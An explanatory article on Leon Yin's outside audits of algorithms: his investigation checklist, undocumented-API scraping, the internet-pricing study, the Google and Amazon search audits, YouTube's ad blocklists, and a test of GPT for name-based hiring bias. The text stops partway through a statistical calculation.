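# Leon Yin's method of auditing algorithms from the outside and publishing the evidence

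## How Yin plans, checks and publishes an investigation

Leon Yin is an investigative data journalist who tests companies' algorithms without seeing the code. These algorithms are the automated rules that software uses to rank, price or filter things. Yin worked at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the technology industry, until July 2023 and then moved to Bloomberg News. He has done most of his investigations with reporting partners.

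A test of this kind is an outside audit, also called a black-box audit. It uses only the inputs an outsider can send to a system and the outputs they can see. Penn HCI's *AI Auditing*, a set of university course slides, describes the aim as drawing conclusions about such systems by inference, "without inside access". Inside access would mean reading the code, training data or logs, or questioning the staff.

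Reporters work from the outside mainly because companies do not give them access. In The Markup's *Our First Year* (2021), the newsroom's founder, Julia Angwin, compared the job with covering airlines. Airline reporters can request records from the Federal Aviation Administration, so they have little need to inspect the planes. Angwin argued that no such agency oversees the big technology companies, so reporters have to do the inspecting themselves. In *Auditing Algorithms*, a survey of the academic field, Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) also note that what algorithms show people keeps changing and soon disappears. Auditors therefore have to record it while it is still on the screen.

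Much of that recording is scraping, which means using a program to collect data from web pages. A better source is often the API (application programming interface) behind the page, a channel through which one program requests data from another. Yin (2023), in *Finding Undocumented APIs*, compares an API to a government office where visitors make a request, queue and leave with well-formatted data. Websites use APIs to fetch their own content, and outsiders can often query the same APIs even though the company has published no instructions for them. Yin calls these undocumented APIs.

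Some audits also need an experiment. In a paired-input test, the tester sends a system inputs that differ in one feature and compares the answers. Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti used this method in their Bloomberg test of OpenAI's GPT, asking the model to rank equally qualified job candidates with different names, according to the announcement of Chi Hack Night's *Auditing OpenAI's GPT for hiring bias*.

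Yin came to this work from science. He told In Old News, a journalism-training organisation, in April 2023 that he had studied chemistry and then interned at NASA, where he combined data from many seawater studies into one database. He then built data pipelines at Sony, where he first used machine learning. At New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, he learned to design experiments and saw that researchers had barely studied some platforms, including YouTube. Then he heard Angwin speak about "Machine Bias", the ProPublica investigation of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. He had not known that journalism could be so thorough with data. When Angwin founded The Markup, Yin joined as data science editor, but he had never written a story and felt he lacked the authority to edit other people's, so he became a reporter.

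### The checklist

Angwin wanted the hypothesis to come before the data. In her farewell letter to readers of The Markup, she wrote that reporters who search a dataset for a story mostly find curiosities. A hypothesis also has to be something that evidence could refute. A reporter can check whether Facebook broke its promise to stop recommending political groups during a US presidential election, but not whether "Facebook is irredeemably bad."

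The Markup's reporters filled out a checklist before starting a project. In *Pitching Hypothesis-Driven Data Investigations*, Yin (2023) published an adapted version with thirteen questions and credited Angwin and the editor Evelyn Larrubia with the original. The first question is what the hypothesis is, which can take work to develop. The Google search audit, for example, began with a loose question from Yin's partner Adrianne Jeffries, "How much of Google is Google?" Before testing anything, they had to decide which searches to collect, which results counted as Google's, and what to measure on the page.

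The next questions are who is harmed, how many people are affected, who causes the harm, and on what grounds a reporter can hold that party to account. Yin looks for a broken law or a false statement under oath. He admits that luck plays a part. When he and Jeffries began their Amazon investigation, they did not know that an executive had testified under oath about the point they were testing. Novelty matters less. Angwin put scale at the top of the original checklist, and Yin likes subjects where there is "common knowledge but no evidence".

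The reporter next sets down what data the analysis needs, how to collect it, how complicated that will be, which records to discard and how to check the rest for accuracy. The plan has a separate question about classification because the thing an audit measures rarely comes labeled. No dataset has a column that marks a search result as "Google" or a product as "Amazon", for example. The reporter has to create categories, borrow them from an outside source or rely on experts, and then state where the classification fails. The plan must also name the statistical tests, their limitations and the alternatives.

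Near the end of Yin's checklist, the reporter drafts the sentences that the findings would allow, including the story's opening, and imagines the charts. This is useful because a reporter who cannot write those sentences has probably planned to collect the wrong data. It resembles preregistration in science, where researchers publicly file their hypothesis before seeing results. But Yin's checklist goes to an editor, so readers have to trust that the hypothesis came first.

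Yin's quickest safeguard is the viability study, which he describes as the minimum analysis needed to show that something is measurable and that a pattern exists. His investigations take about a year, so learning early that a story won't work saves a lot of time. The study may confirm the story, rule it out or turn up a better one.

### "Still Loading"

That last outcome produced "Still Loading", Yin and Aaron Sankin's 2022 investigation of internet prices. Yin's original task was to reproduce a 2020 study by three Princeton researchers. They had used the lookup tools on internet providers' websites, which list the plans sold at a given address, and found that providers were overstating their coverage to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator.

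Yin tried the technique on one provider in one small city. He found pockets of fast and slow service at the same price, and when he added census data, he found that lower-income areas got the slow service more often. This turned a policy story about coverage reports into a consumer story about people paying the same price for a much worse product. In 2018, the National Digital Inclusion Alliance, an advocacy group, had accused AT&T and Verizon of this practice, which it called "tier flattening", based on their marketing materials, but nobody had tested the claim against actual offers on a large scale.

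A hypothesis drawn from one city's data has to be tested in other cities. The trial had taken weeks because a program had to operate a web browser for every lookup. According to The Markup's *Journalists, You Should Be Looking for Undocumented APIs. Here’s How to Start* (2023), finding the APIs behind the lookup tools let Yin and Sankin sample 21 cities in two days.

The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022) sets out the full design. The reporters chose AT&T, Verizon, CenturyLink and EarthLink because hand checks had shown that all four charged one price for different speeds, a practice called tier flattening. They left out Comcast, which did not do this, and Charter, whose slowest offers were still fast. Because they chose companies that practise tier flattening, the results don't show how common it is across the industry. In each state where at least one of the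 four operated, the reporters picked the largest city served and drew a random 10 percent of the addresses they had for every census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people.

Between April and October 2022 they sent about 1.6 million queries and got back about 1.15 million offers in 45 cities. They kept the cheapest plan at each address and labelled it slow if the download speed was below 25 megabits per second (Mbps), the FCC's minimum for broadband at the time. They compared neighbourhoods using 848,618 offers in 38 cities, after dropping places where speeds hardly varied.

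AT&T charged $55 a month for both 0.768 Mbps and 300 Mbps, and some customers faced a price per megabit 398 times what others paid. Fortune's *Internet providers are giving poorer, less white U.S. neighborhoods worse connectivity* (2022), a republication of the news story, describes a New Orleans resident named Neville, whose connection was almost 400 times slower than what AT&T sold for the same price in Lakeview, a mostly white, upper-income part of the city.

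The reporters made three comparisons within each city to see who got the slow offers. They compared the poorest quarter of addresses with the richest, and the quarter in the least white areas with the quarter in the whitest. They also compared addresses by the lending-risk grades on 1930s maps from the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federally sponsored body. Lenders often refused mortgages in the areas it coloured red as "hazardous", which is where the word "redlining" comes from. The reporters counted a disparity when the share of slow offers differed by at least five percentage points.

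The companies say they choose where to upgrade their networks for business reasons. Yin and Sankin therefore ran a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how likely an address is to get a slow offer when other factors are held equal. They adjusted for population density, the number of competing providers and the share of households that already subscribed to broadband.

| Areas compared | Cities tested | Cities with a disparity | Cities where it survived adjustment |
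|---|---|---|---|
| Lower vs upper income | 38 | 35 (92%) | 26 (68%) |
| Least vs most white | 32 | 21 (66%) | 10 (31%) |
| Redlined vs best-graded | 22 | 22 (100%) | 13 (59%) |

Some of the gaps behind these counts are wide. In Oklahoma City, AT&T offered slow speeds to 53 percent of addresses in lower-income areas and 7 percent in upper-income ones. In Kansas City, Missouri, it offered them to 68 percent of addresses in formerly redlined areas and 12 percent in the areas with the best grades.

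The income result is more robust than the race result. The article's introduction states that disadvantaged areas still got the worst offers more often "in the vast majority of cities" after adjustment. The regression does not support that claim for race alone, because the gap remained in fewer than a third of the cities at the same five-point threshold. Arguably, the adjustment goes too far, since households may decline to subscribe because the service is slow and expensive. Even so, the evidence that race matters separately from business conditions is much weaker than the headline figure of 66 percent suggests.

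The article lists other limits. The reporters used the speeds the companies advertised and did not measure the speeds customers received. The income and race data describe block groups, not individual households. Digitised redlining maps existed for only 22 of the cities. The regression left out any factor the reporters had no data on. A pattern of outcomes also cannot show what a company intended.

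### Showing the work

The article just described is a methodology article, which The Markup published beside a news story under the label "Show Your Work". It gives the data sources, definitions, analysis, limitations and the company's response, and names the outside experts who reviewed a draft. The data and code go on the code-sharing site GitHub, where Yin's profile links to the materials for the internet, Amazon, Google and YouTube investigations.

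A statistician's review of a draft of "Still Loading" changed the analysis. The statistician warned that neighbouring addresses probably get the same plan for the same reason, so the reporters could not treat them as independent observations, as common significance tests do. The reporters dropped p-values (the probability of a result at least as uneven as theirs if there were no real difference) and used the five-point threshold instead. They note that a threshold based on p-values would have flagged more disparities.

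The company under investigation also sees the method. Angwin calls this "adversarial review", reasoning that nobody has a stronger incentive to find a mistake. The Markup shared data, code and analysis before publication, but never the news story itself. Sharing the method carries risks because a company that learns how reporters get their data can cut them off, though Amazon did not do so when Yin and Jeffries showed it theirs.

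The four internet providers got the draft methodology in September 2022, and none disputed the core finding that they charged the same price for different speeds. AT&T called the analysis "fundamentally flawed" because it ignored the company's low-cost plans and a $30 monthly federal subsidy, which together could make service free for eligible households. That is a fair point about what some poor customers pay, but it does not explain why the standard plan costs the same at such different speeds. AT&T would not disclose how many customers used the discounts. Verizon referred the reporters to the trade group USTelecom, which said old networks can cost more to run than fibre. CenturyLink's parent company, Lumen, denied considering race and called the method "deeply flawed" but did not identify a specific flaw. EarthLink, which rents its lines from other carriers, did not reply.

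Yin also reports analyses he decided against. He told In Old News that if different reasonable choices give similar answers, readers can see that he has not picked the one that suited the story. For "Still Loading", he and Sankin tried the income definitions in a federal lending law, the Community Reinvestment Act, and found disparities in 97 percent of cities instead of 92. Using fixed racial cut-offs instead of quarters gave 60 percent rather than 66. The article misprints its main result in that second comparison as 60 percent, but readers can catch the error because the results section gives the correct figure.

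Yin publishes his evidence mainly to build trust. It is his way of telling readers that "we're not p-hacking", meaning that the reporters have not rerun the numbers until something looked significant. He compares it to the way reporters post a public-records request online with the documents they received. Yin sends his requests to a website, then publishes what he asked for, what came back and what he did with it. The comparison fits his analysis well, since anyone can rerun it, but it fits his data collection less well because a website may return different results for the same request a year later.

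Other newsrooms have used the material. The Markup's *Journalists* (2022), a "story recipe", explained how to find a local story in the data, and Online Journalism Awards' *Still Loading* records original reporting by nine local outlets. The Markup also released a guide to sampling internet plans in one's own city. A new sample would test the findings, whereas local stories based on the same dataset only spread them.

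### Inspect Element and teaching

Yin has collected his techniques in *Inspect Element*, a free online guide to auditing algorithms and running data investigations. OpenNews' *Leon Yin* describes him as its main contributor. He writes the chapters as notebooks, which mix explanation with code the reader can run. In the chapter on undocumented APIs, the reader opens a browser's developer tools, types "spicy" into Amazon's search box, watches the request that fetches the suggestions, and turns it into a short program that works for any word. *Browser Automation* (Sapiezynski and Yin, 2023) covers the slower technique of controlling a browser with a program. The checklist is also a chapter. It is dated 13 August 2023 and appears to be the newest, and there is no sign that Yin extended the guide in 2025 or 2026.

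He teaches the same material in person. In March 2023 he ran the API tutorial with Dhruv Mehrotra of *Wired* at NICAR, a conference for data journalists. He has also spoken about The Markup's audits at the Network Science Institute's *Leon Yin* event, and he presented the GPT résumé test at Chi Hack Night in April 2024. CUNY's *Leon Yin* lists him as an adjunct lecturer at the City University of New York's journalism school. It also lists a 2023 Philip Meyer Award for the use of social-science methods in "Still Loading."

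## Measuring what Google and Amazon show their users

Yin's two search audits, both with Adrianne Jeffries, relied on undocumented APIs. One API supplied the queries they ran on Google for a 2020 investigation. They used another to identify which products in Amazon's search results were Amazon's own, for an investigation published in 2021.

### Finding an undocumented API

Yin's exercise with Amazon's search box shows how to find the API request behind its search suggestions. A browser builds a page by sending many separate requests to servers, and the "Network" tab in its developer tools lists them. The reader filters the list to show only API calls and types "spicy" into the search box. A new request appears with the file name "suggestions", a strong hint about its purpose. The response is in JSON, a format that stores data as labelled values, and includes the value "spicy ramen". If the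 same phrase appears under the search box, the reader has found the right request.

The browser can copy that request as a command, and a free website converts the command into Python code. The code works immediately, but it includes eighteen parameters, which are settings that tell the server what to return, and cookies that identify the session. Yin removes the unnecessary ones step by step, leaving four parameters and no cookies. The "prefix" parameter holds the word the shopper typed, so replacing "spicy" with "cookie" or "sock" fetches new suggestions. A short loop can then work through a long list of words, pausing for a second between requests.

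Yin claims three advantages for collecting data from an API over reading it off the visible page. An API often returns fields that the page never displays. In the YouTube audit, the structure of the response let Yin and Aaron Sankin tell a blocked keyword from an obscure one. But nobody outside the company has a guide to what these fields mean, so reporters have to work out the meanings from many examples and check them with sources.

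APIs are also more reliable. A program that reads a page's code can break whenever the company renames part of the page, whereas the site itself usually depends on the API. The third advantage is scale, which made "Still Loading" possible. An API request uses fewer resources than a full page load in a browser, and a program can send many requests at the same time.

But reporters can lose access to undocumented APIs. The Markup notes that Twitter and Facebook withdrew official APIs that researchers had relied on, and undocumented ones come with even less of a guarantee. A site can also block heavy users. Yin warns workshop groups not to all send the Amazon request at the same time, because Amazon will block everyone. Most sites don't have an API that provides the data a reporter needs, so finding a useful one takes some luck.

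### How much of Google is Google?

In 2004, Google co-founder Larry Page told *Playboy* that web portals had a conflict of interest when they put their own content above other sites'. He said Google wanted to send people to the right place as fast as possible. By 2020, Google's results pages had answer boxes, maps, videos and links to further Google searches. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Google's Search Results* describes how Jeffries and Yin measured the space these features took up.

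No current random sample of Google searches is public, so the reporters collected popular searches from an undocumented API behind Google Trends every six hours from 5 November 2019 to 7 January 2020. A program ran the queries from a server in New York, without logging in, using a browser that imitated an iPhone X. It saved the code and a screenshot of each results page. After removing repeated queries and 1,539 corrupt pages, the reporters had 15,269 searches. They put the corrupt pages at about one percent of the distinct searches, but the share works out to about nine percent from their counts.

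The next step was to classify everything on the page:

- **Google** covered links to Google's own products, including YouTube and further Google searches, and any text in an answer box that did not link out.
- **Non-Google** covered links to other websites, including links inside Google's answer boxes.
- **AMP** covered pages that outside publishers write in a format created by Google and that Google serves from its own computers.
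- **Ads** covered paid results.

An answer box could therefore count partly as Google and partly as non-Google. Yin and Jeffries wrote more than 60 parsers, small pieces of code that each recognise one kind of result from clues in the page's code.

The parsers classified each result but did not measure its size or position. To measure these, Yin and Jeffries developed a technique they called web assay, after the laboratory tests in which biologists stain a sample to see what is in it. They loaded each saved page back into the imitation iPhone, which displayed it as a user would see it. The program then located every classified element, recorded its position, width and height, and could colour it by category. It cut off anything outside the area of interest and added up the pixels.

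The formula for Google's share is

Google's share = G / (G + N + M + D)

where G, N, M and D are the total pixels covered by Google, non-Google, AMP and ads across all the searches. The formula leaves out white space, the search bar and other standard parts of the page, which together fill 28.7 percent of it. Google's share of the full page was 41 percent, so its content covered about 29 percent of everything on the page.

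Google's results took up 62.6 percent of the first screen, compared with 19.2 percent for non-Google results, 12.1 percent for AMP and 6.1 percent for ads. In one in five searches, the first screen had no non-Google results. On the full page, non-Google results took up 44.8 percent, slightly more than Google's.

The "first screen" is an approximation. Pages varied in length from 1,400 to 9,100 pixels, so the reporters stretched or shrank them to a common length and took the top 15 percent. That is about 750 pixels of an average page, close to the phone's 812-pixel screen, but 15 percent is 210 pixels of the shortest page and 1,365 of the longest.

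The headline figure also depends on the definitions, and the article reports what happens when they change:

| Definition | Google's share of first screen | Non-Google share of first screen |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 62.6% | 19.2% |
| AMP counts as Google | 74.7% | 19.2% |
| AMP counts as non-Google | 62.6% | 31.3% |
| Ads count as Google | 68.7% | 19.2% |
| Any answer box with an outside link counts wholly as non-Google | 48.6% | 33.2% |
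| Only traditional links count as non-Google, and only special boxes as Google | 83.1% | 10.8% |

Google had the largest share of the first screen under every definition. Whether it also led on the full page depends on whether AMP is counted as Google. If it is, Google led with 54.3 percent.

Google's spokesperson, Lara Levin, objected to several of the categories. She said AMP results were plainly links to outside publishers, and that featured snippets, which quote a passage from another website, can send that site valuable traffic. She declined to provide traffic data. Each test in the table changes one definition, but Google wanted both AMP results and featured snippets reclassified. With both changes, the published areas add up to about 49 percent for Google and 45 percent for non-Google results, so Google would still lead narrowly. Levin's complaint about "feedback" links matters much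 less because they covered 0.05 percent of the first screen.

Her objection to the sample is harder to answer. She said trending searches produce more AMP results and more knowledge panels, the boxes of facts about a person or thing, than ordinary searches do. The reporters had suspected as much about AMP, and they found knowledge panels in three-quarters of their searches. Their breakdown by topic also suggests that the choice of queries matters a great deal, since Google's content filled about 69 percent of the first screen for entertainment searches but only 47 percent for business searches. The 62.6 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for all Google searches, though it is a good measurement of trending searches that winter.

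The measurement seems sound. Jeffries and Yin checked 741 coloured pages by eye and found errors in 74, mostly where the program had undercounted a result's area. Correcting them changed no category's share of the full page by more than a tenth of a percentage point. They did not check the effect on the first screen separately, although the headline figure comes from there.

Measuring page area cannot settle whether Google treats competitors unfairly. Levin argued that quick answers help users, but the audit did not test this. The European Commission has since examined fairness directly. Its *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found that Google Search ranks Google's own services, including flights, hotels and maps, more favourably than similar services from other companies. The Commission used its power to demand information from Google's parent company, Alphabet, four times in 2024.

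### Amazon's brands in the top spot

The Amazon audit did examine ranking. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* explains how Jeffries and Yin collected popular searches. They typed letters and numbers into the search boxes of two shopping sites and saved the suggestions, much as in Yin's tutorial. They also took lists of top searches from the website Amazon runs for its sellers. They ran the resulting 11,342 queries on 21 January 2021 from Washington, D.C., using a desktop browser without logging in.

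The reporters then had to work out which products were Amazon's. The company sold goods under more than 150 trademarked names, many of which were not recognizable as Amazon's. Amazon's site had a filter for "our brands", and the API behind it returned the matching products for any search. These included both Amazon's own labels and brands that other companies make to sell only on Amazon. The reporters added devices such as Kindles, which the filter left out, and got a list of 137,428 products. The list was probably incomplete, because Amazon had told Congress in 2019 that it sold about 158,000 products from its own brands.

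Only 3,492 of the searches returned at least one of these products on the first page, and the reporters analysed those. They compared each group's share of all the positions in the search results with its share of the top spots:

| Type of listing | Share of all positions | Share of top spots | Top-spot share ÷ position share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon brands and exclusives | 5.8% | 19.5% | 3.4 |
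| Competing brands | 76.9% | 20.8% | 0.3 |
| Sponsored products | 17.3% | 59.7% | 3.5 |

Amazon's products were over-represented in the top spot by a factor of 3.4, almost the same as products whose sellers had paid for their position. They took the top spot in 19.5 percent of searches where Amazon had a product on the page, and in about 6 percent of all 11,342 searches.

A product may come first because shoppers like it. The reporters therefore tested whether ratings and reviews could explain the ranking. They took the first and second unsponsored products from the same page, which gave them 1,415 pairs, and trained a model to predict which one Amazon had put first. The model could use seven features:

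- the difference in star ratings
- the difference in the number of reviews
- whether the product was among the most clicked for popular searches
- whether Amazon sold it
- whether Amazon shipped it
- whether it was an Amazon brand or exclusive
- a random number, as a control

The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree checks a few things about a pair, such as whether one product has more reviews than the other, and then picks a winner. The reporters used 500 trees with at most three checks each. They repeatedly trained the model on nine-tenths of the pairs and tested it on the remaining tenth, so that it could not succeed by memorising the answers.

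With all seven features, the model was right 73.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The reporters then removed one feature at a time, retrained the model and measured how much worse it did. Accuracy fell to 63.5 percent without the Amazon-brand feature, 69.9 percent without the number of reviews and 71.9 percent without star ratings. Even removing the random number lowered accuracy to 72.3 percent, so the effect of star ratings is barely distinguishable from noise. A model that used only the Amazon-brand feature was right 70.7 percent of the time, nearly as often as the full model.

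This is strong evidence that brand predicts the top spot better than the other features tested, but weaker evidence that Amazon's formula favors the brand itself, because the model lacked some obvious reasons for ranking a product highly. Jeffries and Yin had prices but left them out, since pack sizes and materials differ. They had no data on return rates or sales, and their click data covered only some of the products. If Amazon's brands were cheaper or sold better, some of the effect of price or sales would have appeared in the model as an effect of brand.

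Of the Amazon products in the top spot, 83.9 percent had the label "featured from our brands". Amazon's spokesperson, Nell Rona, called these "merchandising placements" and said they were neither search results nor advertisements. Amazon's code put them in the grid of search results and marked them as sponsored, although shoppers did not see that mark. Rona said Amazon does not favour its brands "through search", but declined to answer dozens of other questions.

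Amazon could have produced these pages in two ways. Its ranking formula might score its own brands higher, or a separate rule might reserve the first position for them and leave the rest of the ranking neutral. Either way, an outsider would see an Amazon product at the top, and brand would predict the winner in the random forest. The difference hardly matters to a shopper, but a regulator would need to know which method Amazon used before deciding whether to change the formula or ban the reserved position.

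By a rough calculation from the published figures, Amazon's products held about 13 percent of the top spots that were neither sponsored nor "featured", compared with about 7 percent of unsponsored listings. They were still over-represented, but by a factor of about two, and this estimate rests on only about 110 searches. Most of the advantage at the top came from the labelled placements.

Internal documents can show more about how Amazon promoted its own brands. *Amazon copied products and rigged search results to promote its own brands*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Wire, drew on thousands of pages of company files and was published the same week as the audit. The files showed that Amazon's private-brands team in India had manipulated search results to promote its products. The Markup presented its audit as quantitative evidence for such accounts. The two kinds of evidence complement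 each other, but documents about India don't establish how the American site worked.

### What economists found

Economists call it self-preferencing when a platform treats its own products better than comparable ones from other sellers. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) filled several gaps in the audit. The researchers recruited 184 frequent Amazon shoppers, who installed a browser extension that recorded what Amazon showed them. The extension captured 3,019 real searches, including any personalisation Amazon applied, instead of searches by a program with no shopping history.

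The researchers used a regression to compare products within the same search. Before any adjustment, Amazon's brands appeared about six positions higher than other products. After the researchers adjusted for price, delivery speed, ratings, reviews and how closely the product's title matched the search, an advantage of just under four positions remained. Leaving out price had made the advantage look larger, because Amazon's brands were about 30 percent cheaper than similar products, which is a legitimate reason to rank them higher.

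The remaining advantage was about 60 percent as large as the boost from sponsorship, and ranged from 30 to 60 percent across versions of the analysis. The researchers estimated it separately from the effect of sponsorship, which suggests that promoted positions did not fully explain it. But like Jeffries and Yin, they could not see how often shoppers clicked on or bought each product.

Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023) reached a different result in Europe. In *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, they criticised the Markup audit for leaving out price, and analysed more than a million daily observations of products on Amazon's German, French and British sites. After similar adjustments, they found that Amazon Basics products were 46 to 50 percent less visible than close competitors. However, they measured visibility across the whole site and counted only unsponsored results. If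 they left out placements like "featured from our brands", they may have missed the main source of the advantage that Jeffries and Yin found.

In all of these comparisons, Amazon's products may differ in some way that researchers cannot observe and adjust for. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, addressed this problem by measuring change over time. In September 2023, the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which made it subject to rules against self-preferencing. Soon afterwards, the average advantage of Amazon's products fell from 30 positions to 20, while other major brands stayed where they were. Waldfogel reasons that the hidden qualities of products are unlikely to change so abruptly, so the fall suggests that at least part of the earlier advantage was Amazon's choice.

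Even if Amazon favours its own brands, shoppers may not be worse off. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) tested this in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*. Their browser extension hid Amazon's brands from one randomly chosen group of shoppers, hid an equal number of random products from another, and changed nothing for a third. More than 1,500 people completed a set of shopping tasks. Those who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings but fewer reviews, and their searches took no longer.

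The researchers used these choices to model how much shoppers valued each product. They estimated that removing Amazon's brands would reduce consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, by 5.5 percent, or 18 cents per search. The experiment also helps with the question the audit left open. Amazon's brands ranked about four positions above products that looked similar on the page. The gap fell to about two positions after Farronato and colleagues accounted for qualities that shoppers seemed to value but the data did not record, suggesting that roughly half of the apparent favouritism reflected what shoppers wanted.

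In the model, moving the brands down by four positions did not help shoppers either. It reduced consumer surplus by 0.33 percent, because some people prefer Amazon's brands and benefit from finding them quickly. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including a figure for price sensitivity that the researchers took from outside data. The study covers only short-run effects on shoppers, so it does not estimate whether competing sellers who lose the top spot eventually leave the site or develop fewer new products. Fradkin took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after the team had finished the research.

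## Changing one input at a time on YouTube and in GPT

The Amazon audit could not fully separate favouritism from what shoppers wanted. Paired-input tests avoid much of this problem because the tester controls how the inputs differ. Yin used them with Sankin on Google's advertising portal for a 2021 Markup investigation, and with Alba and Nicoletti on GPT for a 2024 Bloomberg investigation.

### The missing space

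YouTube advertisers can choose which videos carry their ads. When they type a keyword into the Google Ads portal, it initially suggests up to 20 videos and 20 channels. In 2017 many large companies said they would stop advertising on YouTube because of hateful videos, and Google promised stricter controls. Yin and Sankin wanted to know whether advertisers could still use hate terms to find videos.

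In an early trial, the reporters searched for "White genocide", the name of a racist conspiracy theory, and the portal showed no videos. When they removed the space, it showed relevant ones, so they suspected that Google was checking each search against a list of forbidden phrases.

They could not confirm this from the screen, because swear words and gibberish also produced no videos. Yin credits a colleague, Surya Mattu, with suggesting they watch the portal's network requests, which led them to the undocumented API behind the search. For a blocked phrase, the API returned an empty pair of brackets, `{}`, while for an obscure phrase it returned the usual labels with nothing in them, `{"videos": [], "channels": []}`.

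The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) describes how the reporters checked this interpretation. They sent 20 random strings of characters, and all returned the labelled but empty lists. They then sent 150 terms based on YouTube's own examples of forbidden content, such as "terrorist recruitment", and 75.3 percent returned the bare brackets. A few terms returned channels but only a grey placeholder for a video, which the reporters called a partial block.

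The hate terms came from the civil rights group Muslim Advocates, a glossary on the website RationalWiki, and the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremist groups. The reporters started with 2,039 candidates and removed people's names, local chapters, obscure terms and coded phrases. They also dropped any term that did not bring up a hate-related video among the portal's first 20 results. The article does not explain how blocked terms, for which the portal showed nothing, passed this filter. Researchers at Harvard's Shorenstein Center vetted the 86 terms that remained.

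The advocacy groups Color of Change, MediaJustice, Mijente and Muslim Advocates supplied 175 terms for the second list, which The Markup described in *How We Discovered Google’s Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021). The same kind of filtering left 62 terms.

| | Hate terms | Social justice terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms tested | 86 | 62 |
| Blocked in November 2020 | 28 (32.6%) | 17 (27.4%) |
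| Partly blocked | 0 | 3 (4.8%) |
| Blocked after The Markup contacted Google | 55 more | 32 more |
| Still available afterwards | 3 | 10 |

The evidence that Google treated social justice terms more harshly comes from individual pairs of terms, not the totals, because Google had blocked about a third of each list. Advertisers could search for "White power" but not "Black power", and for "all lives matter" but not "Black Lives Matter". However, "Black girls matter" and "Black trans lives matter" worked, so Google was not blocking every phrase of that form.

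Google blocked "Muslim", "Christian", "Jewish" and "Buddhist" as single words. When the reporters added "fashion" to each, only "Muslim fashion" stayed blocked. Google also blocked every term from the advocacy groups that contained "Muslim", including "Muslim parenting".

The reporters also made small changes in spelling to work out how the blocks operated. Google had blocked 17 hate phrases of more than one word. When the reporters removed the spaces, ten of them returned a full set of suggestions, three were partially blocked, one returned empty lists and three stayed blocked. Google blocked "White nationalist" but not "White nationalists" or "White nationalism". It blocked any search that contained the letters "sex" or "Nazi", even inside a longer word, so it could write broad blocks but had used narrow ones for most hate phrases. The Markup inferred that Google had done so deliberately,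 but an old list that nobody maintained would look much the same from outside.

Google's spokesperson, Christopher Lawton, confirmed that the blocklist existed and did not dispute the findings or the method. He said the hate terms "should not have been searchable". Google blocked 44 more of them, then another 11 when the reporters asked about the 14 that were still unblocked. Lawton did not explain why Google kept the social justice terms blocked and added 32 more, among them "Black excellence" and "civil rights". The additions raised the blocked share of the social justice list from 32 to 83.9 percent.

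Google also changed the API response that had made the audit possible. Newly blocked terms now returned labelled but empty lists, as gibberish did, so the API no longer distinguished a new block from a search with no matching videos. The Markup concluded that Google had effectively made the investigation impossible to replicate. That is true of the original test, but the reporters could still identify new blocks among the terms on the two lists by comparing the new responses with the full results they had recorded in November 2020.

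The audit covers only the search tool for US advertisers, and videos it suggests may still be barred from carrying ads. The reporters tried to advertise on seven videos containing racist propaganda and far-right conspiracy theories. The portal marked the campaign "eligible", but no ads ran in three days. Lawton said a second filter would have stopped them. Most of the suggested videos were not hateful, and news outlets had posted the majority of the 1,311 that came up first for the hate terms.

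### Names on résumés

The GPT test adapts an older kind of experiment. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some with distinctively White names and others with distinctively Black ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) says the White names got about 50 percent more callbacks. It also describes a larger study in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported in 2022 on about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names.

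Bloomberg's own account of the project, *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems* (Online Journalism Awards), says the reporters reproduced "a classic hiring discrimination study" but doesn't name the study. The reporters had noticed new services that used chatbots to screen candidates for recruiters, and some of these services ran on GPT.

Bloomberg's *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024) describes how the reporters derived 800 names from North Carolina voter records and census data, with 100 for each combination of two genders and four groups (Black, White, Hispanic and Asian). They took real job descriptions from Fortune 500 companies for financial analysts, software engineers, HR specialists and retail managers. GPT-4 wrote eight nearly identical résumés for each role, and the reporters edited them to have the same education, years of experience and last job title.

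In each trial, they gave every résumé a random name from a different group, shuffled the order and asked GPT to rank all eight. They did this about 1,000 times per job with GPT-3.5, the most widely used version at the time, and also tested GPT-4. The résumés were not quite identical, so assigning names at random gave each group the same chance of getting any résumé that was slightly better. Shuffling did the same for any advantage in being listed first.

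The favoured group changed with the job. For the financial analyst role, GPT ranked names distinctive of Asian women first more than twice as often as those of Black men. For the HR role, which women usually hold, it ranked women's names first more often. According to ZDNET's *4 ways AI is contributing to bias in the workplace*, OpenAI replied that results from the unmodified model might not reflect how customers use it, and that businesses could remove names before submitting résumés. Removing names would stop GPT from favouring candidates by name, but a résumé can reveal race or gender in other ways.

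### What chance produces

Bloomberg reported that GPT-3.5's preferences "would fail benchmarks used to assess job discrimination" (quoted in FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings*, 2024). The quoted passage, the award entry and the description of the published data do not name the benchmarks. The most likely one is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, which flags a group whose selection rate is 80 percent or less of another group's (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 2024).

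If Bloomberg did use that rule, it was a poor fit for this experiment. Suppose GPT had no preference and chose the top candidate at random 1,000 times. Each of the eight groups would come first 125 times on average, but the counts would vary. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a count typically falls from its average, is

√(1,000 × 1/8 × 7/8) ≈ 10.5

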